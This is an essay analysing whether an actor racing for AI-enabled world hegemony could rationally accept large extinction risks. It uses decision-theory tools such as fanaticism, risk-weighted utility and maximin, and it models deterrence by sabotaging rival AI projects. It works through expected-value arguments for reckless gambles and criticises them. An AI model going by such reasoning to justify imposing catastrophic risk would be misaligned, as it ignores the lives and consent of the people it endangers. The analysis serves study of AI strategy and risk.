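In the table below, there is a 0.1% chance that the future is vast, in which case hegemony is worth 1,000,000. Otherwise, hegemony is worth 3 and shared survival is worth 1. All values are in units of ordinary shared survival, and R compares the average value of hegemony with that of shared survival.

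| Shared survival if the future is vast | Average for shared survival | R | Does the actor accept a 90% risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,003 | Yes |
| 10,000 | 11 | 91 | Yes |
| 100,000 | 101 | 9.9 | No |
| 333,333 | 334 | 3 | No |

In the last row, hegemony is three times as good as shared survival whether the future is vast or not. R is therefore 3, the same as it would be if the actor ignored the strange theory. To justify a 90% risk, the actor needs a reason to think that a vast future would be slightly more than ten times as good under its own rule as in a shared world.

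### Do the replies to the mugger help?

The economist Robin Hanson replied to Yudkowsky within days, in a comment that the encyclopedia entry *Pascal's mugging* dates to 21 October 2007. He suggested that a claim to control the fate of a huge number of people should start with a very low probability, because hardly anyone can be in that position. If one person in a population of N decides everyone's fate, a randomly chosen member has a 1/N chance of being that person. Making N a thousand times larger makes the claim a thousand times less likely, so the mugger gains nothing by naming a bigger number.

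This has little force against an ordinary bid for hegemony. A random person has at best one chance in eight billion of becoming ruler of the world, but the president of a country that leads in AI has much better odds. If there are only two serious contenders, the starting probability for each might be close to a half.

The reply has more force against the claim that today's decision will settle the fate of 10²³ future people, the number Bostrom estimated our local supercluster of galaxies could support. Only about one person in 12 trillion would be alive at the decisive moment. But this rarity also reduces the chance that *shared survival* leads to such a future. It therefore removes the vast future from both sides of the comparison and leaves the actor with whatever R it had for the near term.

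Very low starting probabilities also cause trouble when the evidence is good. In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), Yudkowsky imagined a stranger who offers to save a googolplex of lives, snaps his fingers and makes a giant silhouette appear. Anyone who started with a low enough probability would still have to believe the stranger was a fraud. Similarly, a government that had ruled out AI-based dominance from the start would remain unconvinced even after a rival had disarmed its neighbours.

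A related reply is that promises lose credibility faster than they grow. Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, continue Bostrom's story as a dialogue. Their Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will deliver x days of bliss at

1/[1,000,000 × (x + 1,000)].

However large x is, the promise is then worth less than a millionth of a day on average, so Pascal keeps his wallet. The mugger answers that his boss has arranged for 2ˣ colleagues to silently promise the same reward, so the total again grows without limit. Pascal replies with a formula that falls even faster. The mugger complains that Pascal is choosing his probabilities to get the answer he wants, and Pascal admits he has no independent reason for the new formula.

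*What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness*, another forum post, argues that the most promising way to justify refusing the mugger is to be extremely confident that he is lying or mistaken. It accepts that this won't prevent every reckless gamble, since some long shots can still be worth taking even as their probability falls.

How fast credence falls as h grows matters for hegemony too. Suppose an actor thinks h is probably 3, but gives a 1% credence to h = 100, and each further tenfold increase in h is ten times less credible. Each of these possibilities then adds 1 to the expected h, and the first eight, which go up to an h of a billion, are enough to justify a 90% extinction risk. But if each tenfold increase is a *hundred* times less credible, all of them together add only about 1.1, so the expected h stays near 4 and the actor refuses the gamble.

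The actor has better grounds than Pascal for choosing the faster fall in probability, because very large values of h require more assumptions. For h = 3, it may be enough that the actor likes being in charge. For h = 1 billion, a shared world might have to stay on Earth forever while the hegemon captures the Sun's energy and values each additional unit of it equally. Each extra condition makes the claim less likely, but the probability still may not fall fast enough to offset the increase in h.

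Hiller and Hasan answer that there could be many muggers. They imagine a stranger in the alley who suggests that somebody else might reward Pascal with 1,000 quadrillion days of bliss for refusing. Pascal has no reason to think this less likely than the mugger's offer, absurd as it sounds, so the two possibilities cancel. The mugger had tricked Pascal into considering fantastic rewards for paying while overlooking equally fantastic rewards for refusing. Yudkowsky had thought that finite possibilities would not cancel exactly, so tiny differences between them would still dominate the decision. Hiller and Hasan reply that Pascal has no reason to expect the difference to favour paying.

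This works well against the 0.1% chance that h = 1,000,000. If the actor has no real evidence for that theory, it should also consider a 0.1% chance that h = -1,000,000, perhaps because its successors would use their unlimited power to torture people for millions of years. The two possibilities cancel out, leaving an expected h of about 3. There may be more evidence for the bad possibility than the good one, since many rulers have been cruel and none has made life a million times better.

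The reply doesn't work against an ordinary chance of success. If an attempt has a 50% chance of bringing hegemony, holding back does not have an equal chance of bringing it. Hiller and Hasan accept this limit. In their example, Pascal steps away from the mugger because doing so makes it less likely that the man will knock him out.

They also point out that asking for the wallet is evidence against the mugger's claim, because someone with such powers would hardly need ten livres. This applies only partly to AI. A company that could build superintelligence would still need enormous amounts of money and electricity, so a request for public funding doesn't show that it is bluffing. But a government should be suspicious if the company promises to hand over control of the world, because a company that had that power could keep it.

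### Doubling the Earth

A series of reasonable-looking gambles can add up to a fanatical one. Suppose a game offers a 51% chance of doubling everything of value in the world and a 49% chance of destroying it. One round raises the expected value by 2%, since 0.51 × 2 = 1.02. In the hegemony gamble's terms, p is 49% and h is 2, just above the 1.96 that the formula requires. A player who wins faces the same choice again, with twice as much value at stake.

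| Rounds | Chance that anything survives | Size of the prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 2 | 1.02 |
| 5 | 3.5% | 32 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 0.12% | 1,024 | 1.22 |
| 20 | 0.00014% | about 1 million | 1.49 |

A player who plans ten rounds is taking a single gamble with a 99.88% risk of extinction for a prize of 1,024. Adding an eleventh round raises the expected value, as does every round after that, so someone who followed this reasoning would never stop and would be certain to lose everything eventually.

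The economist Tyler Cowen put this game to Sam Bankman-Fried, who then ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, in the Conversations with Tyler interview *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (2022). Cowen first asked whether a follower of the utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham should be risk-neutral about social welfare. Bankman-Fried said yes and added that he felt very strongly about it. Cowen then described the game and asked whether Bankman-Fried would keep playing, double or nothing.

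The forum post *Fermi paradox and the St Petersburg paradox* quotes Bankman-Fried's one firm condition, that the two Earths must not interact. If they were in the same universe, people might have eventually settled the second one anyway, so the game wouldn't really double the value.

Cowen set that aside and asked whether repeated play wouldn't end in nonexistence. Bankman-Fried answered, "Maybe you St. Petersburg paradox into an enormously valuable existence." Cowen reposted the exchange two years later on Marginal Revolution in *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization* (2024).

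The St. Petersburg paradox concerns a game in which someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The player wins $2 if this happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possible result adds $1 to the expected winnings:

½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

The sum is infinite, so a risk-neutral player should pay any price to play. Hájek and Jackson observe that most people wouldn't pay more than $20. In both games, ever larger prizes with ever smaller probabilities drive up the expected value. Cowen's game is worse for the player, though, because a St. Petersburg player always wins at least $2, while a player who never stops doubling the Earth is sure to end up with nothing.

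One classic answer to the St. Petersburg paradox is that nobody could pay the largest prizes. If the bank has only 2⁴⁰ dollars, or about a trillion, the game is worth just $41. Resource limits protect the player less in Cowen's game. If value is proportional to population, it can double 43 times as the population grows from eight billion to Bostrom's 10²³. A risk-neutral player would accept about one chance in four trillion of surviving all 43 rounds, because the expected value is 2.3 times that of not playing.

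Bankman-Fried was answering a hypothetical question, but he expressed a similar view elsewhere. Constantin's *Why Infinite Coin-Flipping is Bad* quotes him from an April 2022 interview with 80,000 Hours, which advises on high-impact careers, as saying that doing good has no diminishing returns: "more good is more good." FTX collapsed in November 2022. In a note dated 17 November on *Sam Bankman-Fried high risk approach to crypto*, 80,000 Hours withdrew its presentation of him as a positive example. A jury later convicted him of fraud.

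His downfall doesn't refute risk neutrality, since good bets can lose and fraud isn't a fair coin toss. The exchange is more useful as evidence that an intelligent billionaire could sincerely defend the reasoning behind the hegemony gamble.

A series of gambles can also lead to almost certain death when each one looks much better than Cowen's. Kosonen describes a case by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas in which the devil visits someone with one year left to live. He offers ten years instead, with a 99.9% chance of success and immediate death otherwise. He then offers a hundred years at 99.9% of the previous chance, and so on. After ten trades, the person has a 99% chance of living for ten billion years. After 50,000 trades, the chance of surviving is below one in 10²¹. Each trade is hard to refuse on its own, which is one reason some philosophers think rejecting fanaticism has serious drawbacks.

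An actor that won hegemony would probably face further gambles, such as whether to build a still more powerful and less predictable AI. Suppose an actor with h = 2 has survived a 49% extinction risk and won. If the next system would double the value again, the actor should accept another 49% risk for the same reason as before. But if no outcome can be worth more than 3 to the actor, the second gamble is worth at most 0.51 × 3 = 1.53, which is less than the 2 it already has, so the actor should decline.

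## Which decision rules refuse the gamble, and at what cost?

An actor can refuse a gamble that will almost certainly fail only by also refusing a trade that looks very favorable. Suppose it starts with shared survival for certain, and can trade that for a 99% chance of a future ten times as valuable, with extinction otherwise. Each further trade makes the future ten times more valuable again and multiplies the chance of reaching it by 0.99, so after enough trades extinction is almost certain.

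| Trades accepted | Chance of success | Value of the prize |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 10 |
| 69 | 50% | 10⁶⁹ |
| 230 | 9.9% | 10²³⁰ |
| 459 | 0.99% | 10⁴⁵⁹ |

Each trade is hard to refuse on its own, like the devil's offers of a longer life, but 459 of them together replace a safe world with a gamble that will almost certainly kill everyone.

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, prove that every way of ranking gambles has trouble with such a series. A reckless rule accepts all the trades, however small the chance of success becomes, so recklessness is nearly the same as fanaticism. A timid rule refuses one of the trades, however large the new prize. The only alternative is to rank each gamble above the one before it but not the last above the first, which violates transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than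 C, then A is better than C.

This trilemma is about chances of success close to zero, but an actor deciding whether to race for superintelligence might face a chance of 50% or 10%. A rule that isn't reckless can therefore still permit the gamble. The table shows how large the payoff ratio R must be before various rules permit an attempt with no rival.

| Rule | p = 50% | p = 90% | p = 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|
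| Expected utility with no ceiling | 2 | 10 | 10,000 |
| Expected utility, ignoring chances below 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 10 | Refuses |
| Expected utility with a ceiling of 20 | 2 | 10 | Refuses |
| Risk-weighted expected utility, r(x) = x² | 4 | 100 | 100 million |
| Judging each option by its worst outcome (maximin) | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Never imposing a serious risk of death without consent | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |

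### Ignoring tiny probabilities

The philosophers Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton argue that people may ignore sufficiently improbable outcomes, an idea that goes back to a 1714 letter by the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli. At an extinction risk of 50% or 90%, this rule doesn't change the decision. The chance of winning is 50% or 10%, which is too large to ignore, so the actor needs the same R as before. At a risk of 99.99%, the chance of winning is 1 in 10,000, and the decision depends on the actor's threshold. An actor that ignores chances below 1 in 1,000 refuses the gamble, but one that ignores only chances below 1 in 100,000 still accepts it for a large enough prize.

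Ignoring small probabilities can make an actor more reckless, because the actor also ignores small chances of disaster. An actor that ignores chances below 1 in 1,000 would accept a 1 in 2,000 risk of human extinction for any gain, however small, even though that risk amounts to four million deaths on average.

It is also unclear what counts as one outcome. A 50% chance of hegemony can be divided into a million slightly different hegemonies, each with a chance of 1 in 2 million, and the actor can't ignore them all. Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by ranking outcomes from worst to best and ignoring only the extreme ends, except to break ties. But the repaired rule still gives strange results near the threshold. It treats a chance of creating 10⁸⁰ good lives as no better than a chance of creating one, if the first chance is slightly below the threshold and the second slightly above it.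 In *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, Kosonen (2022) adds that people who ignore small chances may accept a series of trades that is sure to leave them worse off.

Smith defends the rule by arguing that people can't calculate with unlimited precision, so any sensible rule must allow a small margin of error. On this view, if we may ignore outcomes with no chance of happening, we may also ignore those with almost no chance. Wilkinson replies that the new rule would need a margin of error too, and so would the one after that, until we could ignore every outcome.

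Monton argues that maximising an average makes sense only for someone who gambles many times, and nobody lives long enough for extreme long shots to average out. Wilkinson answers that morality concerns the whole world, where countless people make separate choices whose results do average out. This is fair for charitable donations but not for extinction, which would end everybody's gambles at once, so Monton's argument is strong in this case. But it applies equally to a single 50% gamble with humanity and a one-in-a-million gamble, and a rule of ignoring tiny probabilities would prevent only the second.

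### A ceiling on utility

A utility ceiling of 20 rules out the gamble only when the extinction risk is above 95%, so the ceiling has to be low to affect choices that leaders might really face.

Beckstead and Thomas find that ceilings lead to extreme caution even when the odds are ordinary. Suppose 10 billion years of happy life would bring someone almost to the ceiling. One coin toss offers them 10 billion happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. Another offers 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. Given the ceiling, they should choose the first toss, because the extra second of misery matters more than the extra happy years.

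A ceiling can also make the decision depend on unrelated facts. For example, an actor might care about all good lives in the universe and have a utility of v/(v + 1), where v is their total value. Extinction leaves 0 units of value, shared survival brings 1 and hegemony brings 10. If there is no other life in the universe, R is 1.82 and the critical risk is 45%.

If astronomers discovered a distant civilisation worth 100 units, the totals would become 100, 101 and 110, R would rise to 9.2, and the critical risk would rise to 89%. The actor should then accept an 80% risk of human extinction that it would have refused before the discovery, even though it can never affect that civilisation. Wilkinson makes the same kind of objection with the ancient Egyptians, whose happiness should have no bearing on what we do now. The objection doesn't apply to a selfish leader, who can cap the value of his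 own rule and ignore everyone else.

Some bounded utility functions avoid the problem. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) gives the example of a function that assigns a utility of −2⁻ᵛ to a future of value v. Adding 100 units of distant value divides every utility by the same number, so R doesn't change. The function's upper bound prevents fanaticism about good outcomes, but it has no lower bound, so even a minute chance of a sufficiently terrible future would outweigh everything else. A future with a value of −100, for example, has a utility of about −10³⁰.

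Kosonen shows that an actor who adds up everyone's wellbeing and then applies a ceiling will sometimes choose a policy that is better for nobody and worse for some. For example, two people might each want as much wellbeing as possible on average. Under a policy called "together", a coin toss gives both of them 10 units or both of them nothing. Under "apart", the toss decides which of them gets 9.8 units, and the other gets nothing. Both people prefer "together", which gives each an average of 5 units instead of 4.9. An actor with the utility v/(v + 1), where v is total wellbeing, chooses "apart" because it guarantees a total of 9.8.

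That looks like a plain mistake, but anyone who thinks a 10% chance that everybody dies is worse than the certain death of a random tenth of humanity already accepts part of the drawback shown by Kosonen's result.

Finally, an actor may be unsure whether its utility should have a ceiling. If it treats this like any other uncertainty and averages the theories, Beckstead and Thomas show that the theory without a ceiling determines the choice once the prize is large enough. An actor that gives 99% weight to a theory on which h = 2 and 1% to a theory on which h = 1,000 has an average h of about 12 and a critical risk of 92%. It could instead follow only the theory it finds most credible, as some philosophers recommend, but it would then ignore every other theory, even one it thought nearly as likely.

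### Giving more weight to the worst outcomes

The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility keeps the utilities the same but changes how much the probabilities count. The actor starts with the utility of the worst outcome, then adds each possible improvement in utility multiplied by r(x), where x is the probability of doing at least that well. If r(x) = x, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(x) = x², an improvement with a 50% chance gets a weight of only 25%.

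Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, defends this kind of caution with the example of a birdwatcher who enjoys every new species equally. She can visit a reserve where she is sure to see 49 new species, or one where she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. She would maximize expected utility by gambling, since the expected number of new species at the second reserve is 50, but choosing the sure 49 seems perfectly reasonable.

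With r(x) = x², an attempt at hegemony is worth (1 − p)²h and holding back is still worth 1. So R must exceed 1/(1 − p)², and the critical risk is

p* = 1 − 1/√h.

The critical risk falls from 75% to 50% for an actor with h = 4, and from 33% to 18% for one with h = 1.5. Risk weighting therefore matters at the odds leaders might face, but it doesn't set an absolute limit on the risk an actor will accept. Beckstead and Thomas point out that the actor is still reckless unless its utility has a ceiling, because a large enough h can make up for any reduction in the weight.

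As Russell notes, risk weighting can make an actor avoid information. This is a serious drawback. Suppose h = 2.5 and the actor's safety method has a 50% chance of working perfectly. If it doesn't, an attempt has a 40% extinction risk. Attempting now therefore has an overall extinction risk of 20% and is worth 0.8² × 2.5 = 1.6.

The actor could instead test the method first. If the test shows that the method is flawed, an attempt is worth only 0.6² × 2.5 = 0.9, so the actor will hold back. Testing therefore gives an even chance of 2.5 or 1, which is worth 1 + 0.5² × 1.5 = 1.375. The cautious actor prefers to go ahead without the test, even though the test would remove all risk of extinction, because it knows that a bad result would make it hold back and it would now rather take the chance. An ordinary expected-utility maximiser would never give anything up to avoid free information like this.

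### When caution recommends extinction

Pettigrew shows that risk aversion can also favour *hastening* human extinction. In the example, a donor can leave things as they are, pay to reduce extinction risk, or pay for a peaceful and painless end to humanity. There are four possible futures:

| Future | Value | Probability if the donor does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| A billion years of great happiness | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
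| A mediocre or shorter happy future | 10¹¹ | about 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% |
| A billion years of misery | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

Reducing extinction risk maximises expected utility, since a long happy future is a hundred times as likely as a long miserable one. But for a moderately risk-averse donor, with the risk function r(x) = x^1.5, the best choice is to fund human extinction. The weight on the happy future drops from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 32 million, while the weight on the miserable one rises from 1 in 10 million to 1.5 in 10 million. The miserable future therefore gets almost five times as much weight as the happy one.

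This result depends on the premise that the future might be far worse than extinction, by as much as the best future is better. In the hegemony gamble, extinction is usually the worst outcome, so the same risk aversion favours restraint. The result also depends on the numbers used, since with r(x) = x^1.5, making the happy future about two and a half times as valuable is enough to reverse it. Pettigrew doesn't recommend extinction, and leaves open whether readers should reject risk aversion, the values in the table or something else.

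An actor that takes the miserable future seriously has another reason not to seek hegemony. Pettigrew suggests that one way such a future could arise is if a small oligarchy enslaves everybody else. Gaining hegemony could make that more likely, even if the AI obeyed its makers perfectly.

### Whose attitude to risk should count?

Buchak argues that someone choosing for another person should, unless they know otherwise, assume that person is as cautious as anyone could reasonably be. Pettigrew illustrates the idea with eight climbers roped together below a dangerous slope. If the leader falls, everyone will be badly hurt. All eight place the same value on reaching the summit and avoiding injury, but three are too cautious to continue. The leader can't consult them in time and should turn back, even though five of the eight would go on.

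Pettigrew thinks Buchak's principle goes too far, because it would let a one-in-a-million chance that somebody objects rule out an otherwise sensible risk. A government may build nuclear power stations even if a few reasonable people consider them too dangerous. Pettigrew would average everyone's attitudes to risk and give cautious people extra weight. If people with r(x) = x² get three-quarters of the weight and risk-neutral people get the rest, a 50% chance counts for about 31%, and R must exceed 3.2 for the rule to accept a 50% extinction risk.

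This is a good reason for a leader not to apply his own risk tolerance to eight billion other people. But it only addresses how cautious he should be. He would also have to use *their* utilities, and most of them would gain little from his hegemony or lose by it, so their R would be far below 3.2.

### Maximin and the rights of other people

Under maximin, an actor chooses the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. If holding back guarantees survival, its worst outcome has a utility of 1, while the worst outcome of an attempt has a utility of 0. The actor therefore refuses an extinction risk of 50%, 90% or 99.99%, however large the prize.

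Maximin also rules out a one-in-a-trillion risk. Someone who followed it in daily life couldn't cross a road to collect a large inheritance if staying at home were perfectly safe. But staying at home isn't perfectly safe, since the roof might fall in. Death is then the worst outcome of both options, so maximin ranks them equally. Similarly, if humanity might die out even without an attempt, maximin ranks a 1% risk and a 99% risk equally, as also happened when extinction had infinite disutility.

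A constraint against imposing risk on others applies however much the actor, or even the world, would gain. An absolute version would forbid imposing any risk of death on people who haven't agreed to it. That would rule out driving past pedestrians, flying aircraft over houses and treating a patient whose infection might spread to a nurse.

A more workable version of the rule forbids only serious risks, perhaps anything above one in a million for each person. It could also allow practices like driving, in which most people both impose risks and benefit from being allowed to impose them. This version allows ordinary activities but still rules out the hegemony gamble at a 50%, 90% or 99.99% chance of success.

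A limit on each person's risk has a flaw of its own, since it applies equally to a one-in-a-million chance of killing one pedestrian and a one-in-a-million chance of killing everybody. The second would kill 8,000 people on average, so it would need a stricter limit. Constraints can also forbid an act that would save lives. If humanity faces a 30% extinction risk from other causes, and an actor's own superintelligence would cut the total to 10%, a strict constraint might still forbid the actor from building it.

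These are real difficulties, but they arise for very small risks or for attempts that make humanity safer. They are no reason to let a government turn a safe world into one with a 50% chance of extinction. For that choice, a constraint on serious risks has the smallest drawbacks of any rule here. Its weakness is practical, because it can't persuade a leader who doesn't care about other people's rights.

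### Giving up transitivity, or the theory

An actor that gives up transitivity can accept each trade in the opening series and still prefer shared survival to the gamble reached after 459 trades. This fits most people's reactions, but it leaves open what the actor should do at 50% or 90%. If all the gambles are available at once, each is worse than some other option. The actor might also pay a small fee to swap the last gamble for shared survival, accept the same trades again, and pay the fee each time the cycle repeats.

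Beckstead and Thomas aren't inclined to give up transitivity, but they think their results could reasonably make others more willing to. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel gives a simpler answer in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024). He argues that formal decision theory is a tool that stops working when values are huge, and that people can set it aside without being irrational.

This is a sensible response to someone who offers 10⁴⁵⁹ units of value. It is less helpful for an actor with h = 3 and a 50% extinction risk, because those numbers aren't huge and the attempt still has the higher expected utility. An actor that sets the theory aside in this case needs another reason to refuse, such as the rights of the people it might kill.

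### The defence of fanaticism

Because every alternative has such drawbacks, some philosophers accept fanaticism. Wilkinson argues that our horror of it is weak evidence against it, since people judge small probabilities badly. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. These studies weaken the intuition against a one-in-a-trillion gamble, but not the intuition against a 50% chance of extinction. If leaders also treat a 1% risk as zero, they may be too willing to race.

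Wilkinson's main argument starts from the idea that distant events unaffected by our choice shouldn't change which option is better. In a simple case, shared survival adds 1 unit of value, an attempt has a 50% chance of adding 2.1, and we are very unsure how much value exists elsewhere in the universe. Adding 1 unit makes the universe's total value slightly more likely to reach any given target, and adding 2.1 units raises that probability by about 2.1 times as much. Because the attempt succeeds only half the time, it raises the probability by about 1.05 times as much as shared survival does, so it is more likely to reach the target.

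If the uncertainty is wide enough, this holds for every possible target. The attempt is then better by stochastic dominance, which favours an option that is at least as likely to reach each level of value and more likely to reach some. If distant value shouldn't matter, the attempt must also be better when that value is ignored. The same reasoning works for a one-in-a-million chance of slightly more than a million units, which leads to fanaticism.

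Russell objects that the idea about distant events contradicts stochastic dominance if we apply it without restriction. His example uses the St. Petersburg game, played for units of value instead of dollars. Under option H, the game is played only if a coin lands heads, and under option T, only if it lands tails. H and T are equally good. Suppose the game will also be played in a distant galaxy if the same coin lands heads.

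| Near option | Result, including the distant galaxy |
|---|---|
| H | 0 with probability ½, 4 with probability ¼, 8 with probability ⅛, … |
| T | 2 with probability ½, 4 with probability ¼, 8 with probability ⅛, … |

T is now clearly better, because it yields 2 where H yields 0 and otherwise has the same chances, so the distant galaxy did matter. Russell examines two arguments for fanaticism and finds neither persuasive. Russell finds that the most general versions of the principles behind them conflict with fanaticism, while narrower versions support it. But Russell also thinks that every consistent position is strange and that it is too early to be confident in any of them.

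Wilkinson replies in *Egyptology and Fanaticism* by limiting the principle to distant events that are statistically independent of our options. This excludes the galaxy that depends on the same coin, and the argument for fanaticism still works. But Wilkinson acknowledges that the narrower principle, together with stochastic dominance, goes well beyond fanaticism and supports nearly everything that expected value theory recommends, including its neutrality about risk.

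That matters for ordinary odds as well as tiny ones. A leader who thought hegemony was ten times as valuable as shared survival could refuse a 50% risk of extinction by being cautious about value. If the narrower principle is right, he can't refuse for that reason, at least when he is judging what is best for the world. He could still deny that his rule would be ten times as good.

Fanaticism also has drawbacks. Beckstead and Thomas show that a reckless actor values any chance of an infinite reward above any finite good. They imagine a future civilisation that could build a utopia but spends nearly all its resources looking for a way to create infinite value. The search is hopeless, and the civilisation grows ever more certain of that, but it never stops because it never becomes completely certain.

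### When the rival will race anyway

Most of this debate concerns a choice between a gamble and a safe world. But if a rival will race regardless, and a second racer adds no danger, even the cautious rules stop recommending restraint. This would be the case if, for example, the extinction risk were 90% whether or not the actor raced, and racing gave the actor an even chance of winning.

| Outcome | If the actor races | If it holds back |
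|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 90% | 90% |
| Subordination | 5% | 10% |
| Hegemony | 5% | 0% |

Racing replaces half the chance of subordination with a chance of hegemony and changes nothing else. For an actor that prefers hegemony to subordination, racing is therefore better by stochastic dominance. Buchak's theory thus ranks racing higher, as expected utility did even with a low ceiling. Ignoring chances below 1 in 1,000 makes no difference, because 5% is far above that. Maximin ranks the two options equally if extinction is the worst outcome. A constraint on adding to other people's risk of death doesn't apply, because the actor adds none.

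If the actor's entry does add danger, caution can matter again. Expected utility clearly favoured racing for the earlier actor with h = 2, l = 0.3 and an even chance of winning, whose entry raises the extinction risk from 40% to 60%. With r(x) = x², racing is worth 0.4² × 0.3 + 0.2² × 1.7 = 0.116 and holding back is worth 0.6² × 0.3 = 0.108. The cautious actor therefore still races, but narrowly, and it would hold back if l were 0.35.

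## Can an actor who accepts the gamble be deterred?

If a leader has decided to gamble, other governments must either change the numbers in his calculation or stop him by force. Fear of losing control restrains a leader only if he believes p is higher than his own critical risk, so two leaders who agree that the risk is 30% can act differently. Evidence about the dangers of AI won't stop a leader with h = 2 unless it convinces him that the risk is above 50%.

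### Guessing a rival's critical risk

Outsiders can see an attempt but not the values of h and p behind it. An optimist with h = 1.2 who puts the risk at 5% would make the attempt, and so would an ambitious leader with h = 10 who puts it at 80%. New evidence of danger might easily stop the optimist but would probably not stop the ambitious leader.

Asking leaders whether they would accept the gamble wouldn't reveal much, because they have reason to sound cautious if they fear sabotage and reckless if they hope a rival will give way. Their spending on safety is a poor guide too, because even a leader willing to accept a 50% risk gains by reducing it first. Abraham and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that both countries see the same risks and benefits, and they list private information and differing perceptions among the limits of their model.

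The public evidence on whether the United States and China would accept the gamble is mixed. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's statement that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which suggests a high h. But they note that his government also let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which seems inconsistent with a determination to win. They also cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that people linked to the United States created nearly all of the story that China is racing for lasting dominance through superintelligence. If he is right, Washington may be trying to deter China from a gamble it isn't taking, and these efforts could give Beijing a reason to start racing.

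### Adding sabotage to the model

Suppose a rival can stop an attempt with probability m. The world then returns to shared survival, but the actor pays a cost k, perhaps in wrecked data centres. Without a competing racer, the attempt is worth

m(1 − k) + (1 − m)(1 − p)h,

which is more than the 1 from holding back when

(1 − p)h > 1 + mk/(1 − m).

If m = 0.9 and k = 0.2, the right-hand side is 2.8. At an extinction risk of 50%, the required h therefore rises from 2 to 5.6.

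The last term is the expected total loss from failed attempts. An actor that keeps trying until it gets past the saboteurs will fail m/(1 − m) times on average, which is nine times when m = 0.9. At a loss of 0.2 per failure, the total is 1.8. The table shows the value that (1 − p)h must exceed.

| Chance that sabotage stops an attempt (m) | k = 0 | k = 0.2 | k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1.2 | 2 |
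| 90% | 1 | 2.8 | 10 |
| 99% | 1 | 20.8 | 100 |

With k = 0, sabotage doesn't change the threshold, even if it stops 99% of attempts, because the actor loses nothing by trying again. If m = 0.9 and the actor tries once a year, it has a better than even chance of getting an attempt past the sabotage within seven years. Sabotage then delays the actor without deterring it, though the delay could save humanity if researchers used it to make AI safer.

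### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues propose basing deterrence on this kind of threat. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, rivals sabotage any state's aggressive bid for sole dominance through AI. They could begin by covertly interfering with a model's training, then move to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Attacks on the project itself mainly raise m, while wider attacks raise k.

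MAIM's name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which each side could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. But Hendrycks and Khoja point out in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation, since the sabotage comes before anyone has a superintelligence.

MAIM is attractive mainly because it could make holding back safer. Take the earlier actor with h = 2 and l = 0.3, whose rival will race regardless. Holding back was worth 0.18 and joining the race was worth 0.46. If the actor could stop the rival's attempt 90% of the time without any loss to itself, holding back would be worth 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.18 ≈ 0.92, and the actor would no longer need to race to avoid defeat.

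Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, doubt that the threat would deter anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja quote them as saying that a state that halts its own programme loses essentially as much as one whose programme a rival destroys. This is the case where k is at or near 0.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage helps even against a determined racer. The racer would have to spend money protecting its project, might choose less dangerous methods to avoid provoking an attack, and would reveal its intentions if it carried on. These benefits are real, but most come from slowing an attempt or making it safer, not from deterring it. Hendrycks and Khoja also doubt that any state would pursue dominance at all costs if it expected such a strong response. That is plausible for an actor with h = 2 but much less so for one with h = 100.

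### Knowing when to strike

The state that threatens sabotage faces a gamble of its own. Let a be the probability that a suspicious project really is a bid for hegemony, and w the probability that sabotaging it starts a war as bad as extinction. If sabotage otherwise always works and costs the saboteur nothing, striking is worth 1 − w. Waiting is worth (1 − a) + a(1 − p)l, so the state should strike when

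w < a[1 − (1 − p)l].

With p = 20% and l = 0.5, the expression in brackets is 0.6. A cyberattack with a 3% chance of starting such a war is worthwhile if a is above 5%, while a missile strike with a 30% chance requires a to be above 50%. This supports starting with mild sabotage when the evidence is weak. But a state that launched cyberattacks at a = 5% would hit about nineteen harmless projects for every real bid.

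A state that could tolerate defeat has less reason to strike. With l = 0.9, the expression in brackets falls to 0.28, so the missile strike isn't worthwhile even if the state is certain that its rival is bidding for hegemony. But if p is 60% instead of 20%, the expression rises to 0.64. The threat to sabotage a rival's AI therefore becomes more credible as that AI appears more dangerous.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that neither the United States nor China could reliably judge the other's progress. Spies can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm may matter more and is harder to see. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American policymakers with a model that needed much less infrastructure than its American competitors.

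Missed attempts lower m. If sabotage works 90% of the time but the rival detects only 60% of attempts soon enough, m falls to 0.54. With k = 0.2 and p = 50%, the required h drops from 5.6 to about 2.5.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a state could treat fully automated AI research as the line its rival must not cross. They say most projections suggest that such research would take months or years to produce superintelligence, leaving time to respond. They add that threats can work without a precise line, since the United States has never specified which cyberattacks on its infrastructure might bring a nuclear response.

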